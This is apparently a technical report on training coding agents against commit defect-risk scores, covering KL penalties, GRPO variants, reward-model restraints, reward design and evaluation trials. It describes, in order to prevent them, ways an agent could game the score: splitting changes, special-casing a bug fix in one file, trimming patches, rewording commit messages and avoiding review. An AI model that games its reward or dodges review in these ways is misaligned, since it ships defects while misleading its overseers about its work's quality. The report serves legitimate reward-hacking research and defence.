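π*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z

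where R(x) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When comparing two outputs, Z cancels. Training then multiplies the reference policy's odds of choosing one over the other by exp(difference in reward/β).

Suppose the reference policy splits a large change in 5% of its attempts, and splitting raises the reward by 0.131. This is the increase for the 400-line change in the illustrative size model when the reward averages the risks and gives them a weight of 1. At β = 0.05, the odds of splitting rise by a factor of exp(2.62), or 13.7, from 0.053 to 0.72, so the policy splits 42% of the time.

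Now suppose a real improvement, such as searching the whole project for callers before renaming a function, would raise the reward by the same amount. If the reference policy does this search in only 0.5% of its attempts, the penalty discourages the search much more.

| β | Splitting (5% at first) | Real improvement (0.5% at first) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.10 | 16% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 42% | 6% |
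| 0.02 | 97% | 78% |

No value of β favors the improvement. The penalty is larger for more unusual behavior, and a harmful habit the agent already has is less unusual than a good one it has barely tried. A policy that always splits has a divergence of only 3.0 nats, so at β = 0.02 its penalty is 0.06, which is less than its gain of 0.131.

A KL penalty protects better against behavior that the reference policy almost never shows. If that policy has a one-in-a-million chance of putting a second version of the billing code in a new file, the same gain raises the chance to only about 14 in a million at β = 0.05. The penalty can therefore prevent bizarre exploits fairly reliably, but it does little to prevent ordinary shortcuts.

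GRPO can weaken the penalty further by dividing each attempt's reward by the standard deviation of its group. If some attempts in a group split the change, the others don't, and nothing else affects the reward, then the rewards for splitting and not splitting differ by at least two standard deviations, however small the original difference was. The division therefore raises the gain from splitting from 0.131 to at least 2, and a β of 0.05 does little to discourage it. Dr.GRPO omits this division, so the penalty keeps its intended strength relative to the reward.

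### What experiments with KL penalties found

Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty in most of their experiments, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also reports the effect of adding one. At any given distance from the initial policy, the penalized policies had higher proxy scores but not higher gold scores. The penalty only made the policy settle closer to the initial policy, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

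If this result holds for risk scores, a KL penalty can keep a run from going far past its peak, but it can't raise the peak. The team would also have to choose β without knowing where the peak is.

Too strong a penalty can also make results worse. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied models that could earn a reward by solving a problem or by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In one setting, training with little or no penalty made exploits rarer among the rewarded answers. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 removed that benefit, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The stronger penalty kept the model close to the reference policy's mixture of honest and exploitative answers, which had a larger share of exploits than training would otherwise have produced.

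*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent training recipes, including those for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, sometimes omit the KL penalty. A team that added a risk score to such a recipe would have to put the penalty back or find another restraint.

### Rare outputs with extreme rewards

A KL penalty can also fail if a reward model occasionally gives an enormous score by mistake. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays arbitrarily close to zero.

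For instance, suppose the reference policy earns a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy could behave normally 99.9% of the time and produce outputs with rewards above 1,000 the other 0.1%. This would raise its average reward by about 1 or more, with a divergence of only 0.013 nats. Producing rewards above a million in one output per million would raise the average by about the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.00003 nats. The true quality of the policy's outputs would hardly change in either case, since almost all of them would be the same as before.

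Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. If a policy used the best string 1% of the time, it would gain only 0.026 in reward for 13 nats of KL divergence, so a KL penalty would easily prevent the policy from using it.

A risk score is safe from this failure as long as it is a probability, because no commit can score below 0. A team could lose that protection by basing the reward on the logarithm of the odds instead, which has no lower limit. Lowering a commit's risk from 1% to 0.01% reduces the probability by only 0.0099 but the log-odds by 4.6.

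The limited range also has a disadvantage. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with capped rewards, which has no incentive to limit the size of its losses. A defect probability counts a crashed maintenance script and a disabled authorization check as equally bad, so neither the reward nor the KL penalty gives an agent more reason to avoid the second.

A bounded or light-tailed reward can still lead to ordinary overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues prove that optimization under a KL penalty keeps improving true quality if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. They doubt that the errors are independent in practice, and suggest that this is why gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In one of their examples, the reward is accurate for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for average ones, so the highest rewards go to average outputs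 with large positive errors.

Risk scores violate the independence condition more directly. Leaving three files out of the sales tax fix makes the patch worse and also makes the predicted risk too low.

### Restraints that depend on the reward model

A KL penalty does not depend on how reliable the reward model is for a given output. Several newer methods are designed to constrain the policy mainly where the reward is uncertain.

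*Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that the proxy and the true reward are correlated on the reference policy's behavior, and replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence. Its penalty compares how often the trained and reference policies reach each situation and take each action there, rather than only their choices within a situation. In several test environments designed to invite reward hacking, training with this penalty produced more true reward than training with the usual KL penalty.

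Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the same assumption but train against the worst true reward that would be consistent with it. If r is the correlation, P is the average proxy reward in standard deviations above the reference policy's, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the true reward improves by at least

rP − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

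standard deviations. With P = 1 and χ² = 2, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees an improvement of 0.46. A correlation of 0.3 gives −0.65, so the policy might have become worse. The method would then keep it closer to the reference policy.

This is a real guarantee, but the team has to know r. To measure r for a risk score, the team would need an agent's own attempts with their true defects known, and past commits don't provide that. The chi-squared divergence also penalizes rare behavior more heavily than KL does. If the reference policy splits 5% of the time, a policy that always splits has a chi-squared divergence of 19. For a behavior that the reference policy shows 0.5% of the time, the divergence is 199, so the rare improvement is at an even greater disadvantage than under KL.

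Dai and colleagues restrict the policy to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Their reward model also predicts the next word or word fragment in its training data. The method assigns the lowest possible value to any fragment that the data doesn't support at that point, while supported text keeps its normal value, however far it is from the reference policy. In tests with proxies of three sizes, the gold score kept rising with this method, while most of the alternatives, including KL penalties and ensembles of four models, overoptimized.

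For a risk model, this could stop an agent from lowering its score with code unlike anything in past commits. It wouldn't prevent the most likely exploits, because past commits contain plenty of short changes and one-file fixes. Every line of the special case in the invoice file could be supported by those commits. Dai and colleagues also assume a well-trained reward model, but SZZ introduces errors into the training data itself.

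The method of Ono and colleagues, called SignCert-PO, reduces the influence of attempts whose scores are fragile. In methods like GRPO, an attempt becomes more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Most reward models calculate the reward as a weighted sum of internal features. Ono and colleagues work out how much those weights would have to change to move an attempt to the other side of the average:

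Δ = |reward − group average| / (distance of the attempt's features from the group's average features)

They then multiply the attempt's effect on the update by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a threshold. Suppose two patches each score 0.02 above the average, one at a feature distance of 0.2 and the other at a distance of 2. Their values of Δ are 0.1 and 0.01. With ε = 0.02, the first patch keeps 80% of its effect, while the second has its effect multiplied by −1, so the update makes it less likely rather than more.

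The table shows how often a gold model preferred the trained policy's answer to a reference answer.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 15.7% | 27.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% |
| Single reward model | 21.0% | 66.9% | 89.9% | 26.9% |
| Variance-penalized ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 81.8% | 38.3% |
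| Method of Dai and colleagues | 40.4% | 78.3% | 63.1% | 31.3% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

The ensemble did worse than a single reward model on all three summary tasks in the table, which seems to contradict the earlier results. Ono and colleagues used three smaller reward models so that their total size was comparable to the single model's, whereas Coste and colleagues used five models that were each as large as the single one. With a fixed computing budget, one larger risk model could therefore be better than several small ones trained on the same data.

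SignCert-PO did best in three of these four cases, but it still needed the KL penalty. With a very small penalty of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed whether or not SignCert-PO was used. Ono and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its win rate under the gold model, which a team that has to wait months for defects couldn't do.

SignCert-PO could help with a risk model whose scores for eight patches differ by tiny, arbitrary amounts, because a small change to the model would reverse many of those differences. But Ono and colleagues set ε separately for each batch so that a fixed fraction of attempts falls below it, so even if all the differences in a batch were arbitrary, the remaining attempts would still affect the update. The method would also treat the reward for leaving out three of the four files as reliable, because a risk model that learned from thousands of past commits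 that fewer lines mean less risk would need a large change before it stopped favoring short commits.

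## Designing the reward and checking it against real defects

The agent still earns more reward for a lower risk score under an ensemble or a KL penalty. A team can also change what it scores and when the score counts. Nobody appears to have tested the measures below in training with a commit-risk score, so the last column gives the nearest evidence.

| Measure | Exploit it closes | Exploit it leaves | Evidence |
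|---|---|---|---|
| Score the task's combined changes | splitting within a task | splitting across tasks | reasoning only |
| Count the score only if tests pass | tiny patches that fail | defects the tests miss | tests with other learned scores |
| Veto only the riskiest attempts | endless pressure to lower the score | stopping just under the limit | use on finished code, not in training |
| Use the score to choose what people review | earning reward from the score itself | defects reviewers miss | use on finished code, not in training |
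| Remove or fix features the agent sets freely | rewording, reformatting, switching accounts | changing the remaining features | tests of accuracy only |
| Compare attempts at the same task | choosing easy tasks | small, meaningless differences | routine use with other rewards |
| Retrain on the agent's commits | exploits that people have traced | exploits labeled clean | tests on past commits and with gold models |

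### Scoring the whole task

A team can remove the incentive to split a change by scoring the total difference between the code base before the task and after it. In the illustrative size model, the 400-line change then has a risk of 0.197 whether the agent makes one commit or eight. The team should also train the predictor on whole tasks. It can group past commits by pull request or issue number, and label a task defective if any of its commits was defective.

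An agent that is allowed to open tickets can still split its work across tasks. It could fix the sales tax on invoices, open a ticket for each of the other three files, and collect four rewards. The team can prevent this by scoring follow-up tickets together with the original request, or by giving no reward for tasks the agent opened itself.

Neither rule helps if the agent leaves the other three files unchanged. The size model gives the full 40-line fix a risk of 0.058 and the ten-line special case 0.026, so scoring the whole task still favors the special case.

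### Counting the score only when tests pass

The reward T − λs has a flaw that shows up on hard bugs. Suppose every attempt fails, so T is 0 for all of them. With λ = 0.5, a serious 200-line attempt earns −0.07 and an empty patch earns 0. GRPO magnifies the difference, and the agent learns to give up when a bug looks hard. Multiplying instead of subtracting avoids this:

R = T(1 − λs), with λ between 0 and 1

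Both failing attempts now earn 0, so the group has no effect on training. Masud and colleagues describe a method called Posterior-GRPO that follows a similar order, rewarding the quality of a model's reasoning only after the code has passed its tests. They recommend using correctness as a filter for program repair as well.

Once every attempt passes the tests, the risk score alone again determines the reward. Adding tests would help more than adjusting the formula again. If the team hides a refund test from the agent, the attempt that special-cases invoices fails it and gets no reward.

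### Using the score as a veto or to direct review

A veto gives no reward to attempts above a risk limit and otherwise ignores the score, so it puts mild pressure on the policy to lower the score. If the limit excludes the riskiest 10% of the reference policy's attempts, a policy that avoids exactly those attempts has a KL divergence from the reference of −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats, compared with 1.20 nats for picking the best of eight. Once every attempt at a task stays under the limit, the score has no further effect.

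This works only if the limit stays fixed. If the team resets it each round to reject the riskiest 10% of the agent's latest attempts, some attempts will always fail, and the divergence could reach 2.1 nats after 20 rounds. The limit should also depend on the task, or the agent will fail on every sound rewrite of the scheduler and learn to avoid rewriting it. Even then, a veto penalizes sound patches that are wrongly flagged as risky, and an agent can trim a patch until its score falls just under the limit.

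Alternatively, a team can use the score only to choose which patches people examine. Kurup and colleagues intend Prime Video's model to be used this way, with engineers making the final decision on the changes it flags. Some filter like this is necessary because people can't review everything. According to *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026), GitHub recorded one billion commits in 2025 and was processing 275 million a week by early April 2026.

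*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes a model that can save reviewers work by filtering pull requests from agents. In a test on 33,707 pull requests, it caught 69% of those needing the most review effort when reviewers looked at 20% of the total. However, it predicts effort rather than defects, and it relies on simple cues such as file types and patch size, which an agent could learn to change.

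If reviewers' findings feed into the reward, an agent may still benefit from a low score, because reviewers are less likely to look at its code. The team can remove this advantage by reviewing some low-risk patches at random and dividing the penalty for a defect by the chance of review. Suppose the base penalty is 1, and reviewers examine half of the high-risk patches and 5% of the low-risk ones. The penalty for a defect found is then 2 in a high-risk patch and 20 in a low-risk one. The expected penalty for a defect that a reviewer would notice is 1 in both groups, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding review. However, the reward becomes noisier, because a few large penalties replace many small ones.

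### Removing features the agent can set

Some features take the agent no effort to change, such as the wording of a message, the spacing of the code, and the account that submits it. Removing these features lowers accuracy more for some predictors than for others.

Removing the style and purpose features from Prime Video's model lowers its F1 only from 0.846 to 0.832. F1 varied between rounds of testing with a standard deviation of 0.070, so the drop could be due to chance.

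On Apache projects, the loss could be much larger. Hesamolhokama and colleagues found that a random forest using twelve change metrics had an average AUC of 0.774, compared with 0.750 for a model using only the number of added lines. Size therefore seems to provide most of the metrics' predictive power, although the comparison doesn't show how well the other metrics would do without it.

KG-Commit's predictions also depend on wording. A simplified version that used only the links among commits, developers, files and issues had an average AUC of 0.673, and adding words from the commit messages and changed code raised it to 0.756. KG-Commit also assigns each commit a purpose by counting keywords in its message. A message that contains "test" twice and "fix" once counts as a testing commit, so an agent could change the assigned purpose by repeating a word.

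A team can often fix such a feature instead of removing it. It can run a formatter on every patch before scoring, have a separate model write the commit message from the code changes, and use the same author-experience value for all the agent's work.

Size needs more care because, if the team drops it and refits the model, related features such as the number of functions will partly stand in for it. It may be better to keep size when fitting the model, then enter the same value for every attempt when scoring. In a logistic regression, this removes only the size term's effect on how attempts compare. More complicated models may produce odd scores when the entered size doesn't match the other features. Either way, the reward stops reflecting whatever real benefit comes from writing less code.

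### Comparing attempts at the same task

An agent that chooses its own tasks can lower its average risk score by choosing easy ones. GRPO and best-of-n selection prevent this by comparing attempts at the same task. The score then has to distinguish good attempts from bad ones within a task, and a published AUC doesn't measure that ability.

A team can measure this ability before training, using tasks on which several attempts pass the visible tests but some of those fail held-back tests. For each task, it pairs every failing attempt with every sound one and counts how often the failing attempt has the higher risk score. If that happens in only about half the pairs, the score has no value as a reward for defects of that kind, however high its AUC. The team should also omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Dr.GRPO does, so that tiny differences in risk aren't magnified.

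### Retraining on the agent's own commits

A defect predictor fitted to human commits has to judge agent commits, which look different. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. The median commit by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed 60 lines, compared with 21 for human commits from the same period. In a typical repository, Claude Code's commit messages had 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages.

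The illustrative size model gives those two median commits risks of 0.073 and 0.040, but the agent's commits don't seem to fail more often. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, a rate 32% lower than for human commits. The rate may be lower partly because agents get easier work, but the size difference alone doesn't justify expecting nearly twice the risk.

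Retraining on one agent's commits may not help with another's. Horikawa and colleagues trained models to recognize agents' commits. When the training data included other agents but not Claude Code, a model based on wording had an AUC of only 0.524 for Claude Code. They tested authorship rather than defects, but the result suggests that agents' habits differ considerably.

*CodeFlowLM* (Monteiro, Cabral and Oliveira, 2025) describes a system that keeps a risk model current by processing commits in order and updating a pretrained code model in batches of 50. A commit enters the training data as defective when a fix reveals its bug, or as clean after 90 days without a fix. If a fix appears later, the system changes the label to defective. On 16 of 19 Java projects, the system did at least 5% better than an earlier method that retrains from scratch, measured by the geometric mean of recall for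 defective and clean commits. The test included no commits from agents trained against the score.

KG-Commit's accuracy hardly changed when Hesamolhokama and colleagues withheld labels for up to 200 commits, but their test doesn't fully reproduce the labeling delays a team would face. On Camel, their busiest project, 200 commits is only about 41 days. When the wait ends, the test uses the final label, even if developers took years to find the bug. A team retraining its predictor on recent commits wouldn't have the labels for such bugs yet.

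Labeling defective commits sooner than clean ones can also bias the model against a new agent's style. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 commits in a day, 50 of them defective, and developers find 20 of the defects within 90 days. Until day 90, every labeled commit from this agent is defective, so the model may learn to associate its style with defects. If the team retrains the model during that period, the agent could lower its risk score just by writing shorter commit messages. On day 90, the other 980 commits are labeled clean, including 30 with undiscovered bugs, and the apparent defect rate drops from 100% to 2%. Holding back all labels for 90 days would prevent this swing but slow the response to new exploits.

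Waiting longer doesn't correct labels that SZZ gets wrong, such as the clean label it would give the special case for invoices. Retraining on such labels makes one-file fixes look safer, so the agent writes more of them, and the next round of data contains more false clean labels. Retraining reduced overoptimization in Wolf and colleagues' gold-model experiments, but those experiments had no such loop because the gold model labeled every new answer by the same standard.

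Tests can supply some labels immediately. *Just-In-Time Quality Assurance with Assistance of Automated Defect Prediction and Code Testing* (Tian, Song and Su) uses a risk model to help choose which commits to test with automatically generated tests. If a commit fails a test, the system labels it defective. A commit that passes still goes through the usual waiting period, since the tests may have missed a bug. On 43,011 changes from five projects, the system had 6.3% to 21.6% higher recall than three simpler combinations of testing and prediction, and it ran 2.9% to 24.8% fewer tests.

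Their system tests only the classes that a commit changed, though, so an agent that doesn't edit the refund file also avoids the test that would have exposed the mistake. For an agent's commits, the tests should also cover code that calls the changed functions or repeats the same calculation. People should also label a random sample of these commits, because they can trace a defect to a file the agent should have edited.

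### Checks before and during training

Before training, a team can rewrite finished patches without changing their behavior and see whether the score changes. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) found 94 such rewrites in 28 publications and implemented 39 of them. Typical rewrites rename a variable or turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop. For commits, the team should also test rewording the message, correcting a comment in an old file, and dividing the patch into commits differently.

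The size of a score change matters relative to the usual differences between attempts at the same task. If attempts usually differ by 0.03 and renaming variables lowers the score by 0.04, training will teach the agent to rename variables. The team should also try removing a null check or one of the four sales tax edits, which ought to raise the score. Nam and colleagues have tested commit predictors with reversed changes, but a search for rewrites that lower a commit's risk score would be new. The most demanding version of this search would ask a capable agent to lower the score of a finished patch without changing its behavior.

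During training, the team can give the same tasks to the current agent and the reference agent and compare three numbers:

- commits per task, which rise if the agent learns to split its work
- files changed per task, which fall if it squeezes fixes into fewer files
- lines that duplicate existing code, which rise if it copies functions instead of changing them

The reference agent is a better baseline than human developers, whose median commit grew from 16 lines to 21 between the periods that Horikawa and colleagues compared. In the same data, commits by Claude Code and GitHub Copilot were slightly less likely than human commits to change only one file, so a steady drift toward one-file commits would be a warning. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* likewise found mostly small differences between 2,275 merged pull requests from agents and the same number from people.

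The team can use these numbers to choose which patches to read, but they can't prove gaming, since an agent may touch fewer files because it has stopped making unnecessary edits. The numbers should also stay out of the reward, or the agent will learn to satisfy them too. The Qwen Team trained against its monitor and had to keep extending it.

Reviewers should also audit a random sample of patches, including some with very low scores. They need to see the original request and the surrounding code, but not the risk score or which agent wrote the patch. Audits miss many defects. In the experiment by di Biase and colleagues, reviewers found only 44% of the defects.

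### Comparing the score with later defects

As a final check, the team randomly assigns real tasks to the trained agent or the reference agent and merges the results as usual. It then counts the reverts, incidents and traced bugs from each task over the same period after merging, perhaps 180 days, so that older tasks don't look worse just because their defects have had more time to appear.

The most informative comparison is between the two agents' defect rates on tasks with the same risk score. If tasks scored at 3% go wrong 3% of the time for the reference agent and 6% for the trained one, the trained agent has probably learned to lower its score without lowering its risk. The team should count each defect against the original task, even when the bug is in a file the agent never touched.

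Suppose the true defect rate is 5% for the reference agent and 7% for the trained one. The 5% is realistic, since about that share of Prime Video's production commits led to incidents. The number of tasks needed for each agent is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.07, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1126 / 0.0004, or about 2,200 tasks per agent. The number of tasks needed grows quickly if the rise is smaller or the team misses some of the defects.

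| What the team measures | Rates compared | Tasks per agent |
|---|---|---|
| All defects | 5% and 7% | 2,200 |
| All defects, smaller rise | 5% and 6% | 8,150 |
| Audits that find 44% of defects | 2.2% and 3.1% | 5,200 |
| Reverts, with the same 40% relative rise | 1.1% and 1.54% | 10,550 |

Giving both agents the same tasks can reduce the number of patches needed, because both tend to write defective patches for hard tasks. Suppose both patches are defective on 3% of tasks, only the reference agent's on 2%, and only the trained agent's on 4%. The overall rates are still 5% and 7%, but about 1,200 tasks are enough, or 2,400 patches instead of 4,400. This works for audits and held-back tests but not for reverts or incidents, because the team can merge only one of the two patches.

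A team that merges 100 agent tasks a day would need 44 days to collect 4,400 tasks, and another 180 days before the last one reached its deadline. The team would have the result more than seven months after the trial began, in time to decide whether to use the reward again.
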